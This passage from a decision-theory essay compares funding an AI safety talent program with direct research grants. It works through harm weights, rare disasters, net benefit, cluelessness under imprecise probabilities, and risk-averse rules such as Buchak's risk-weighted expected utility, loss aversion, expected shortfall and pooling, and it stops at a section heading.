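All of these figures assume that w is unrelated to the number of people who go into capabilities. If AI companies hire most heavily when their work does most harm, the two rise together. For example, suppose w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9, and the program produces 2 capabilities-years in the first case and 8 in the second. Both quantities average 5, and multiplying those averages gives a loss of 25 safety-years, but the true average loss is (0.1 × 2 + 9.9 × 8) ÷ 2, or 39.7.

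Measuring harm in safety-years can also mislead, because a high w may only mean that a safety-year is worth very little, which should barely affect the ranking. Suppose a capabilities-year always does 1 unit of harm, while a safety-year is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 0.1. The harm weight w is then equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, with a mean of 5.05, so the formula favors the grants.

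Counting in the fixed units gives the opposite answer. The program is worth 395 units in the first case and −1 in the second, an average of 197. The grants are worth 199.5 and 1.5, an average of 100.5. The program does worse than the grants only where safety research hardly matters, and the difference there is small. To get the same answer in safety-years, the modeler has to divide the average harm of a capabilities-year by the average value of a safety-year, which gives about 0.2, instead of averaging the ratio. Some of the earlier arguments for a high w, such as the view that most alignment work is useless, raise w by lowering the value of a safety-year, so the wide lognormal probably overstates the case for the grants.

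### A rare disaster

A distribution can also describe the outcome itself. For simplicity, this example leaves out ordinary capabilities careers. If one fellow in 1,000 does great harm, the chance that a group of 25 includes such a person is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. The program's total impact is −500 safety-years if the group includes such a person and 40 if it doesn't. The grants have a 1% chance of a total impact of −100 safety-years and otherwise yield 20.

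Program: 0.975 × 40 + 0.025 × (−500) = 26.5

Grants: 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−100) = 18.8

The program still ranks higher, though by a much smaller margin than 40 to 20. The disaster lowers its impact from 40 to −500 safety-years, a harm of 540. At the same 2.5% probability, the ranking reverses once the harm exceeds 848 safety-years, since 40 − 0.025 × 848 is 18.8. The 2,000 safety-years of damage in the earlier example would leave the program at −10.

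The ranking is about as sensitive to the frequency of disasters. If the harm stays at 540, the grants rank above the program when more than about 1.6 fellows in 1,000 cause a disaster. A rate that high can't be ruled out from alumni records, because finding no disasters in the nine-program dataset is compatible with rates up to 4.6 in 1,000. The program would be worth −19 at 4.6 in 1,000 and 40 at a rate of zero.

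The distribution should also include rare successes. If the program also has a 2.5% chance of a benefit of 540 safety-years, its expected value returns to exactly 40. Few successes are that large. The earlier figure for founding a 20-person safety organization was 100 safety-years, so it would take 5.4 such successes to offset one disaster. Offsetting the 2.5% risk of disaster would require about one such founder for every 185 fellows, or two or three among MATS's 446 alumni. Marius Hobbhahn may be one, and a second or third is plausible. But a funder who includes successes because people can name them, and omits disasters because nobody has seen one in a cohort, will overestimate the program.

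### Shared and independent uncertainty

The harm so far has come from a few people. If critics are right that AI safety as a whole has done harm, the problem affects both options.

Suppose there is a probability q that all safety work does as much harm as the funder expected it to do good. The program is then worth 40 with probability 1 − q and −40 with probability q, which averages to 40(1 − 2q). The grants are likewise worth 20(1 − 2q) on average. If q is 0.2, the program is worth 24 and the grants 12. The program remains twice as good as the grants for any q below a half. If q is above a half, both do net harm in expectation, and a funder should pay for neither.

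Shared uncertainty shrinks the program's lead in safety-years, which makes any other harm more important. If the model again includes capabilities careers, and q does not affect their harm, the break-even weight is 4.4(1 − 2q). It falls to 2.7 when q is 0.2 and to 0.9 when q is 0.4.

If each of the program's eight new safety careers has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the expected value is again 24. But five or more of the eight would have to be harmful for the safety work to do net harm, and the chance of that is about 1%, compared with 20% when they all succeed or fail together. Funding more groups reduces the 1% risk but not the 20% risk, and splitting the money between the program and the grants doesn't reduce the 20% risk either.

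Information does help with a shared risk. A funder who knew the sign of safety work in advance would fund the program only if it was positive, and would expect 0.8 × 40 = 32 safety-years instead of 24. This information is therefore worth up to 8 safety-years to a funder about to spend $1 million, and much more to one about to spend $100 million.

Uncertainty can change the ranking only if it affects one option more than the other. If the grants are sure to do good but the program might turn out entirely harmful, the two are equal when the program's chance of harm is 25%. Adding a 20% risk shared by both options multiplies both expected values by 0.6, so they remain equal. Habryka's concern about fellowships that send people to AI companies is specific to the program, so a funder comparing the two options should spend more time on it than on whether AI safety has been good for the world.

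### Why cost per safety-year breaks down

Once an outcome can be negative, a funder can no longer rank programs by cost per safety-year, because the ratio is undefined at zero safety-years and ranks programs backwards when safety-years are negative.

| Result of spending $1 million | Cost per safety-year | Net benefit at $50,000 per safety-year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 safety-years | $25,000 | 20 |
| 1 safety-year | $1,000,000 | −19 |
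| 0 | undefined | −20 |
| −1 safety-year | −$1,000,000 | −21 |
| −500 safety-years | −$2,000 | −520 |

A funder who sorted the second column from cheapest to most expensive would put both harmful outcomes ahead of the good ones.

Averaging the ratio is worse because the error is harder to spot. In the rare-disaster example, the program has a 97.5% chance of costing $25,000 per safety-year and a 2.5% chance of costing −$2,000. The average is $24,325, so adding a chance of disaster appears to make the program cheaper. Dividing the cost by the expected 26.5 safety-years gives about $37,700, which is at least higher than $25,000, as it should be.

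Health economists encountered the same problem with medical treatments, some of which may do harm or cost less than the care they replace. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* says the expected ratio can be interpreted only when two options are compared and all the differences in cost and effect are positive. In *Net Health Benefits*, Stinnett and Mullahy (1998) argued that confidence intervals around such ratios are inappropriate in many situations, and proposed a different framework.

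Net benefit replaces the division with a subtraction:

net benefit = effect − cost ÷ λ

Here λ is the most the funder will pay for one unit of effect. *Cost-effectiveness of medical interventions to prevent cardiovascular disease*, a study of treatments in Tanzania, uses this form with years of healthy life as the unit. Multiplying through by λ gives the same quantity in money. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* lists advantages of net benefit, including that it stays well ordered when the effect is zero or changes sign.

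For a funder who will pay up to $50,000 per safety-year, a million dollars is equivalent to 20 safety-years. The program's net benefit is then 26.5 − 20 = 6.5 safety-years and the grants' is 18.8 − 20 = −1.2, so only the program is worth funding at this price. Averaging over the program's two outcomes gives the same net benefit, since 0.975 × 20 − 0.025 × 520 = 6.5.

Because both options cost the same, λ doesn't affect their ranking, but it does determine whether each is worth funding. The program is worth funding at any λ above about $37,700, and the grants at any λ above about $53,200. A funder who hasn't settled on a λ can try several values, as *A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade* did for an intensive-care treatment, with values from $0 to $100,000.

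The Center for AI Safety's models report research years per million dollars, so cost is the denominator. This ratio can be negative without causing problems as long as the cost is positive.

### The case for more than one distribution

The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen a distribution, but the alumni records and expert interviews provide no basis for choosing between 1 and 10 as the upper end of the interval for w. One criticism is that a funder who picks either value is claiming knowledge that nobody has.

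The usual form of this worry comes from the philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), which separates simple from complex cases. In a simple case, such as helping an old lady across the road, the act might lead through a long chain of events to the birth of a dictator, but it could just as easily prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel. Complex cases have reasons on both sides that differ in kind and don't obviously balance. Talent programs look complex in this sense, because there is no reason to expect the argument that they add researchers to be exactly as strong as the argument that they supply AI companies with staff.

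One response is to represent the funder's beliefs with a set of distributions, known as imprecise probabilities. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If a funder considers both lognormals reasonable, neither option is better, because the program leads the grants by 18.8 safety-years under the narrow one and trails by 2.7 under the wide one. The options aren't tied either, because adding one safety-year to the program would break a tie, but here the program would still trail under the wide distribution. A funder averse to ambiguity would go by the worst case in the set and choose the grants, but that requires an additional decision rule.

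A funder with imprecise probabilities can sometimes still reach a decision. If the mean of w is below 4.4 under every distribution the funder accepts, the program is the better choice, however much those distributions differ in other respects.

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks the sets should be so wide that an impartial altruist can't rank any two actions by their consequences. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he applies this to work on AI control. He considers four possible futures, in which rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or something else prevails. The value of the work is the sum of each future's value multiplied by how much the work changes that future's probability.

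In one of his cases, control work makes the rogue-AI future 2 percentage points less likely and the benevolent future 1 point more likely, with the rest going mostly to "something else". The rogue future has a value of 0.7. The work does good (+0.0058) if the benevolent future has a value of 2.0, but does harm (−0.0122) if that value is 0.2. In another case, the work reduces the risk of rogue AI by the same amount in two versions, but the result falls from +0.0010 to −0.0003 when most of that probability goes to other bad futures instead of the benevolent one.

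DiGiovanni says that his numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point, because he thinks nobody can justify narrower ranges. But the sign of the impact flips because he chose ranges wide enough to flip it. The calculation shows what follows if a funder can't narrow the ranges, and two other arguments support the claim that they can't. The first is that any list of possible effects leaves out many that nobody has thought of. The second is that people don't discover these effects at random, since a bias toward action, personal interests and the opinions of a small community influence which ones they notice. The second argument fits field-building well, because most of the people who have thought hard about its effects work in it.

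If he is right, the reassuring result about shared uncertainty also fails, because the program beats the grants only when q is below a half. A funder whose set includes q values of both 0.4 and 0.6 can't say that safety work does more good than harm, so it can't say that twice as much of that work is better.

### Replies

The simplest reply is to calculate an estimate anyway. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, an essay defending precise estimates, Lewis (2023) quotes Greaves as granting that this response "may in the end be the correct one". But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who took Greaves's argument further, called the response naive.

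In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) answers the main objections. One, which he credits to MacAskill and Soares, is that unknown effects should cancel out in expectation because nobody knows their direction. DiGiovanni replies that ignorance of the direction is different from a precise balance, and that discovering one new effect should change what people expect of the others. Another, from Ngo, is that everyday decisions also involve rough models and unknown possibilities, yet people make them without despair. DiGiovanni replies that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, which he thinks is rare in everyday life and normal for the far future. By that standard, the comparison in the running example fails if a funder accepts both lognormals. The funder can check whether the result depends on such choices by trying several distributions,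 without first settling the philosophical questions.

Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that someone whose belief covers every probability from 0 to 1 can't learn from experience in certain cases. For example, if a set of distributions includes, for each possible rate of disasters, one that puts nearly all its probability on that rate, then following 3,000 alumni without finding a disaster would barely narrow the set. This is a good argument against total imprecision, but DiGiovanni's conclusion requires only a set wide enough to include both signs.

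Choosing a distribution arbitrarily may also be defensible. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that it can be rational to move from imprecise credences to precise ones without new evidence, but never the reverse. On that view, a funder may pick either lognormal, so one funder may reject the grants while another funds them.

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for the best critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays, and that these did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is not very surprising, since DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges. Still, the two best-known entries offer ways to choose between options without settling on a single distribution.

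Elliott Thornley showed that a set of probability distributions can rule out an option even when no single alternative beats it under every distribution. Suppose a third option is a weaker talent program, worth 20 safety-years under the narrow lognormal and 15 under the wide one. The original program is worth 38.7 and 14.8 respectively, and the grants 19.9 and 17.5, so each beats the weaker program under only one distribution. But tossing a coin between the original program and the grants is worth 29.3 and about 16.2, which beats the weaker program under both, so the funder can discard the weaker program. The method doesn't help the funder choose between the original program and the grants, since each is best under one distribution.

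Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, would compare the program and the grants by degree. One of his example measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The program's range of 14.8 to 38.7 has a midpoint of 26.75, and the grants' range of 17.5 to 19.9 has a midpoint of 18.7. The measure is therefore 8.05 ÷ 13.15, or about 0.6 in favor of the program.

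This at least gives an answer, but the answer depends on the most extreme distribution in the set. A lognormal with a median of 0.1 and a 90% interval from about 0.0005 to 21 has a mean of 20. Adding it to the set extends the program's range down to −60 and the grants' range down to 10, which moves the midpoints to about −11 and 15. Doubling the upper end of one interval has therefore reversed the ranking again.

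Vinding and DiGiovanni also disagreed about capacity-building. Vinding thinks unawareness favors it, because much of its value comes from being able to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replied that any real capacity-building strategy could have large side effects that outweigh this benefit. Vinding's argument supports a talent program only if its graduates can change direction when someone discovers a new consideration. A graduate whose skills and salary depend on one line of research may find that as hard as a grantee would.

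## Decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes

A funder who has settled on a distribution of outcomes must still choose a decision rule. Expected value gives a disaster with a 2.5% chance a weight of 2.5%, while a downside-averse rule gives it more. Two funders who agree on the distribution for a talent program can therefore disagree about whether to fund it.

The rare-disaster gamble is a convenient test. The program has a 2.5% chance of producing −500 safety-years and otherwise produces 40, for an expected value of 26.5. The direct research grants have a 1% chance of producing −100 and otherwise produce 20, for an expected value of 18.8. Doing nothing produces 0.

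### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. Expected value multiplies each improvement by the probability, p, of doing at least that well. Buchak's rule multiplies it by a function of that probability, r(p), which starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls. For outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ:

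value = x₁ + r(chance of at least x₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + … + r(chance of xₙ) × (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is expected value. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25 instead of $50, even to someone who values every dollar equally. More generally, r(p) can be p to the power k, where a higher k means more aversion to risk:

Program: −500 + 540 × 0.975ᵏ

Grants: −100 + 120 × 0.99ᵏ

The ranking reverses near k = 1.64, where both options are worth about 18. At k = 2, the program is worth 13.3 and the grants 17.6. The program is worse than doing nothing above about k = 3.0, but the grants are not until k is about 18.

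These values of k are easier to judge when converted into how much more someone cares about the worse half of the possible outcomes than about the better half. At k = 1.64 they care about twice as much, and at k = 2 three times as much. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports Buchak's suggestion that five times is close to the limit of what is reasonable. A ratio of five corresponds to a k of about 2.6, where the program is worth 5.8 and the grants 16.9. By this standard, a reasonable funder could prefer the grants to the program, but a funder would have to go somewhat past the limit to prefer doing nothing to the program.

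Buchak argues that choosing well takes three judgments: how much each outcome is worth, how likely each action is to bring it about, and how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. Expected value allows only one answer to the third. Caution is usually represented by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, but Buchak cites a result by Matthew Rabin that, under this assumption, someone who would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich they were would also have to turn down a toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum.

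Buchak also relies on a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, and winning nothing has a value of zero, the first preference means that 10% of the value of $5 million exceeds 11% of the value of $1 million. The second means the reverse, so no way of valuing the sums fits both. Buchak's rule can fit both because it gives special weight to removing the last 1% of risk.

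In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) replies that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way to attempt this is to describe the outcomes more fully, for example by including the regret of someone who gave up a guaranteed million. Rachael Briggs objects that people who follow Buchak's rule lose a useful way to simplify their decisions. Buchak replies to both that their arguments fail, but accepts that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

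A funder's choices mostly affect other people, which also raises the question of whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak thinks that anyone choosing for people whose attitudes they don't know should use the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes means working out how good a gamble is for each person and then combining the results. Applying the rule to total welfare instead adds up everyone's welfare before evaluating the gamble, which can give a different ranking even if everyone has the same attitude. The person-by-person method doesn't work for future people, because someone who will exist only under some outcomes has no risk-weighted expected welfare to include. Buchak's principle is therefore a weak reason for a funder concerned with future generations to adopt a k of 2.6.

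The rule also gives very little weight to rare successes. Adding a 2.5% chance of an extra 540 safety-years, to match the disaster, brings the program's expected value back to 40. But at k = 2 its value rises only from 13.3 to 13.7, because r(0.025) is 0.000625. The disaster counts 79 times as heavily as the success. A funder following this rule would have to disregard most of the expected value of finding the next Marius Hobbhahn.

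### Loss aversion and weighted linear utility

Loss aversion is a simpler rule that multiplies every loss by a fixed factor, m, and leaves gains unchanged. The program is then worth 39 − 12.5m and the grants 19.8 − m, so they tie when m is 1.67.

That is fairly mild. Stefánsson (2018) discusses a person who turns down an even bet to win $200 or lose $100. If loss aversion were the whole explanation, that person's m would have to be at least 2. At m = 2, the program is worth 14.0 and the grants 17.8. Stefánsson examines an argument that such caution is irrational and finds that the argument depends on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion have reason to doubt.

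Deciding what counts as a loss is difficult, and the choice changes the result for the same program. If the funder measures losses from zero, the program is worth funding until m reaches 3.1. If the funder could always get 20 safety-years elsewhere and counts anything less as a loss, the program stops being worth funding when m reaches 1.5.

Weighted linear utility lets the extra weight grow with the size of the loss. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight, w(x), that is higher for worse outcomes, and then takes a weighted average:

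value = sum of p × w(x) × x ÷ sum of p × w(x)

Here w(x) is a decision weight, unrelated to the harm weight. If gains have a weight of 1 and a loss has a weight of 1 plus its size divided by 500, the disaster of 500 has a weight of 2 and the grants' loss of 100 has a weight of 1.2. The program is then worth 14 ÷ 1.025, or 13.7, and the grants are worth 18.6 ÷ 1.002, which still rounds to 18.6.

Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, give two arguments for this rule over Buchak's. One is that a person may reasonably be more cautious when the stakes are higher. If every outcome in the gamble were a tenth as large, these weights would rank the program first, 2.5 to 1.9. Buchak's rule would divide both values by ten, so the grants would still rank first at k = 2.

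Their other reason is a condition called Betweenness, which requires someone who is indifferent between two options to be equally indifferent between either option and a random choice between the two. Buchak's rule violates it. At k = 1.64, the program and the grants are each worth 18.0, but a coin toss between them is worth 14.6. A funder who followed the rule would give up more than three safety-years to avoid the toss, despite not caring which way it landed. Under weighted linear utility, a coin toss averages the two fractions' numerators and averages their denominators, so a toss between two options of equal value has that same value.

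This is an advantage, but the funder has to choose a weight for every possible size of loss, and there is even less evidence for those weights than for k. If the loss is divided by 2,500 instead of 500, the program scores higher again, 23.9 to 18.8.

### Expected shortfall and maximin

Expected shortfall is the average result in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Bank regulators use it to set how much capital banks need against trading losses. In the worst 5% of cases for the program, half are disasters and half are ordinary results of 40, so the average is −230. In the worst 5% for the grants, a fifth of the results are −100 and the rest are 20, so the average is −4. Doing nothing ranks first because both averages are negative.

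Averaging over only the worst cases is appealing because people want to know how bad the outcome will be if things go badly. Unlike a simple limit on the probability of harm, this rule also accounts for the size of the disaster. But the ranking depends on the cutoff. Over the worst 10% of cases, the grants average 8 and the program averages −95, so the grants rank first. The program ranks first only if the funder averages over more than about the worst 62% of cases.

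Expected shortfall also ignores everything above the cutoff. If the program's result in the best 95% of cases rose from 40 to 4,000 safety-years, its score would still be −230. A funder who used expected shortfall alone would therefore reject very good programs because of their worst 5% of cases. The funder could instead use it to set a limit on acceptable risk and rank the remaining options some other way.

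Maximin scores each option by its worst outcome alone. The program scores −500, the grants −100 and doing nothing 0, and they would score the same even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. The rule appeals to people who want a guarantee or have no probabilities to work with. *Risk*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, gives the standard objection that a good rule should consider every outcome and give more weight to likelier ones.

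Maximin is the extreme case of Buchak's rule, in which r(p) is zero for every probability below 1. It treats two options with the same worst outcome as equally good, even if one is better in every other respect. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) adapts Buchak's rule to include a version of maximin that avoids this problem. That version would still reject both the program and the grants.

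The table gives the value of each option under each rule, including the program with the added 2.5% chance of success.

| Rule | Program | Grants | Program with rare success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 26.5 | 18.8 | 40 |
| Buchak's rule, k = 2 | 13.3 | 17.6 | 13.7 |
| Loss aversion, m = 2 | 14.0 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Weighted linear utility, loss ÷ 500 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 26.8 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | −230 | −4 | −230 |
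| Maximin | −500 | −100 | −500 |

The three moderate rules give similar results when the model leaves out the rare success. When it is included, loss aversion and weighted linear utility favor the program, while Buchak's rule still favors the grants. The choice among these rules therefore matters for a funder who believes that talent programs occasionally produce founders of major safety organizations.

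### Ambiguity aversion

Everything so far assumes known probabilities. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are better known. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains this preference, because if red is less than 50% likely there, black is more than 50% likely.

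*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* argues that people often value an increase in the chance of something good more when that chance is low, and that they are entitled to do so. Someone with this attitude would prefer a definite 50% chance to one that might turn out to be 40% or 60%.

One formula takes the lowest and highest expected values that an option has under any distribution the funder accepts:

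value = α × lowest + (1 − α) × highest

An α of 1 means considering only the worst case, and any α above 0.5 is averse to ambiguity. Under the two lognormal distributions of the harm weight discussed earlier, the program is worth between 14.8 and 38.7 and the grants between 17.5 and 19.9. The program is worth more than the grants when α is below about 0.87.

Uncertainty about disasters hurts the program more. The alumni records are consistent with any disaster rate from zero to 4.6 per 1,000 fellows, which puts the program's expected value anywhere from 40 down to −19. If the grants' 1% risk is known, they rank higher whenever α, the weight on the worst case, is above 0.36, so any ambiguity-averse funder would choose them. But if better records narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 2 per 1,000, the program would rank higher for any α up to 0.74.

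The formula therefore gives a funder a reason to pay for better alumni records. But like Vinding's measure, it depends on the most extreme distributions in the set, so adding one far-fetched distribution can reverse the decision.

### Bad results or bad states of the world

Each of these calculations applied the rule to the difference the funder makes, counting doing nothing as zero. A funder could instead apply the rule to how good or bad the world turns out overall, which can lead to the opposite decision.

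Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a program would lower it by 2 percentage points with probability 0.8 or raise it by 1 point with probability 0.2. With the program, the overall chance is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 11%, or 8.6%. If catastrophe has a value of 0 and no catastrophe has a value of 100, the program raises the expected value from 90 to 91.4, a gain of 1.4. Under Buchak's rule at k = 2, it raises the value from 100 × 0.9² = 81 to 100 × 0.914² = 83.54, a gain of 2.54. Giving extra weight to bad states therefore makes the program look better than expected value does, even though the program might backfire.

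With only two possible outcomes, such aversion never changes the ranking, because the option with the highest chance of avoiding catastrophe is best at every k. Maximin cannot rank the options, since catastrophe is possible under all of them and so each scores 0.

If more outcomes are possible, the ranking can change. Suppose the future has a 10% chance of being catastrophic (valued at 0), a 60% chance of being tolerable (70) and a 30% chance of being excellent (100). One project moves 1 percentage point of probability from catastrophic to tolerable, and another moves 3 points from tolerable to excellent. The second project adds more expected value (0.9 compared with 0.7), but at k = 2 the first is better (1.27 compared with 0.57).

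Aversion to bad states doesn't always favor preventing extinction, however. Mogensen describes an argument by Pettigrew that survival is a gamble, because the future could go terribly wrong. In a simplified model, someone who wants to maximize total welfare but is highly averse to risk should prefer voluntary human extinction. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to distrust such arguments, not as a recommendation of extinction. A funder who wants to avoid the worst outcome must still first decide what that outcome is.

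The difference made can also mean more than one thing. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes valuing a lower chance of catastrophe for its own sake from valuing only a catastrophe actually averted. In the example, the program has a 1.6% chance of averting a catastrophe, a 0.2% chance of causing one, and a 98.2% chance of making no difference. Applying Buchak's rule to all three quantities gives:

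| What the funder is averse to | Gain at k = 1 | Gain at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A bad state of the world | 1.4 | 2.54 |
| Raising the chance of catastrophe | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| Causing a catastrophe or failing to avert one | 1.4 | −0.37 |

A funder who thinks in the third way would reject the program at any k above about 1.4. This attitude counts against nearly all work to prevent unlikely catastrophes, because such work usually makes no visible difference.

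Aversion to bad states has much less effect on a single grant. Suppose the rest of the field produces between 0 and 100,000 safety-years, with every total equally likely regardless of this grant's outcome. At k = 2, the program adds about 26.4 to the value of the total and the grants add 18.8, almost exactly their expected values. This is because one program's disaster hardly changes how bad the worst totals are, even though the funder is still averse to risk.

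### The case against aversion to one's own difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that a purely benevolent person wants the world to be better, which is different from caring about the difference one makes oneself. In one of their examples, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would save more people. His preference does no harm, since it can't make the landslide worse, but no one would call it benevolent.

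Their main target is aversion to risk in the difference made, which does affect decisions. In this version of one of their examples, a coin toss settles how well the world goes:

| Value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 24 |

Option A always makes a difference of 10. Option B makes a difference of 0 or 24 with equal chances, which is worth 24 × 0.25 = 6 under Buchak's rule when k is 2, so a funder averse to risk in their own difference chooses A. But A leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal chances, while B leaves it at 10 or 24 with equal chances. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level and more likely to reach the highest. Someone who cared only about the state of the world seems to have no reason to choose A.

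Option B helps only where things would otherwise have gone badly. Similarly, some safety research matters only if other plans fail, so funders who want to be sure of making a difference may undervalue such backup plans.

Greaves and colleagues also show that people who each apply such a rule can do worse as a group. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If the harm is equivalent to half a life, each safe project is worth 1.5 lives. At k = 2, each risky project is worth 4 × 0.25 = 1, so both people choose the safe project, for a combined value of 3. If both had chosen the risky project, the combined value would certainly have been 4. Ambiguity aversion can cause the same problem when one person can bet on red and another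 on black from the same urn, whose mix of colors is unknown.

Neither argument is an objection to risk aversion in general. Someone averse to bad states of the world would choose option B, and if Rio and Renzo both cared about the total, each would have reason to take the risk when the other did. The arguments also aren't objections to maximizing the expected difference made, which ranks options the same way as maximizing the expected value of the world.

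### Replies

The easiest reply is that, in practice, a funder can estimate what a grant will do but has little idea how good the world will be overall, so it might use caution about the grant's effect as a rough guide to caution about the state of the world. In the coin-toss example, however, this shortcut leads the funder to pick the option that is worse for the world. It can also fail when a grant's success is unrelated to how the world is otherwise going. For example, when the rest of the field could produce anything from 0 to 100,000 safety-years, aversion to bad states at k = 2 ranks the program first, while the same caution about the difference made ranks the grants first.

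Others may accept that the attitude isn't benevolent and still defend it. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, a funder whose fellow founds a dangerous company bears some blame that a funder who did nothing does not. Greaves and colleagues allow for moral reasons other than benevolence, and they consider the idea that making a difference gives a person's life meaning. But they think most people who reason this way are trying to be benevolent, and they doubt that a semi-egoistic imitation of benevolence gives a life meaning.

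This seems right about philanthropists who want the satisfaction of knowing they helped. It is less convincing as an answer to a funder who worries about speeding up AI, because that worry may have nothing to do with meaning or credit.

A different response is to keep the concern with the difference one's actions make but change how it works. *Better difference-making views*, an essay by someone sympathetic to the idea, objects that the standard version singles out doing nothing as the baseline and therefore favors inaction or the status quo. The standard version can also discourage people from persuading others to take fewer risks.

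In the running example with k = 2, a funder starting from nothing prefers the grants to the program. Suppose another funder is about to fund the program, and the first could persuade them to fund the grants instead. Measured from that baseline, and with independent risks, the switch would probably lose 20 safety-years and have only a small chance of preventing a disaster, so Buchak's rule values it at −22. If the other funder were about to fund the grants, the rule would value switching them to the program at −6.6. The first funder would therefore leave either plan in place, even the program, which they consider worse.

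One repair in the essay is to order each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin-toss example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, option A gives 10 and 20, and option B gives 10 and 24. Compared with doing nothing, A is then better by 10 and 10 and B by 10 and 14, so B wins. According to the essay, this makes the idea less appealing, because the comparison no longer shows what an action would change in any given situation. Another repair gives less than proportional weight to very large gains as well as very large losses. That would stop a remote chance of disaster from ruling out everything, but it would also weaken the aversion to harm that led the funder to consider this kind of rule.

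### Pooling many grants

Funders rarely make just one grant, and a large pool of independent risks is safer than any one of them. Buchak's rule reflects this. At k = 2, it values a gamble at the average outcome of the worse of two independent tries. For one program, the worse try may well be much worse than a typical one. For 100 programs together, both tries will include a few disasters and many successes, so the worse try is not far below average.

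The table gives the value per million dollars at k = 2 when a funder applies the rule to the whole pool.

| Number in the pool | Program, independent risks | Grants, independent risks | Program, fully shared risk | Grants, fully shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 17.6 | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| 25 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 21.9 | 18.2 | 13.3 | 17.6 |

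If the risks are independent, the program scores higher than the grants once spending passes a point between 20 and 25 million dollars. A funder who applied the rule to one grant at a time would choose the grants a hundred times and get 18.2 per million instead of 21.9, a worse result by their own standard.

Pooling has an even larger effect on expected shortfall. Over the worst 5% of cases, 100 independent programs average 6.8 safety-years each and 100 sets of grants average 15.9. The grants still rank first, but doing nothing no longer does. Loss aversion has almost no effect if the funder counts only losses for the pool as a whole, because a pooled loss would take at least eight disasters among the 100 programs, and the chance of that is less than 0.4%. Pooling doesn't change the maximin result, because all 100 programs could still fail.

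The same reasoning applies to small funders who care about the field's overall results, because their grants are part of a pool with everyone else's. Greaves and colleagues note that the problem Rio and Renzo face can't arise in a group whose members are averse only to risk in what they achieve together. They then ask why the group should include only those two people, and widening it to everyone leads back to caring about the state of the world.

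Pooling programs does not reduce a risk that they fully share. If one cause would make every program harmful at once, 100 programs are equivalent to one program with outcomes 100 times as large, and the grants still rank higher at k = 2. Some of the harms that worry critics are shared in this way. For example, if safety training in general helps AI companies recruit, it does so across all programs. Other harms may be independent, such as fellows from different programs founding dangerous companies.

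The results differ when the program and the grants share a risk, as in the earlier case of a 20% chance that all safety work does as much harm as it was expected to do good, with no other harms. At k = 2, the program is worth −40 + 80 × 0.8², or 11.2, and the grants are worth half that. Pooling doesn't change these figures per million, and raising k doesn't change their order until it reaches about 3.1, when both fall below zero.

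## Simulations of downside-averse funding decisions

The running example has only a few possible outcomes, so a funder can apply each decision rule by hand. Projects with many possible outcomes need simulations. Since 2023, Rethink Priorities has run them for existential-risk projects, which aim to prevent human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. None of the simulations includes a talent program, but they compare projects that differ in how certain their effects are to be good. Talent programs and direct research grants may differ in the same way.

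### A risky project and a conservative one

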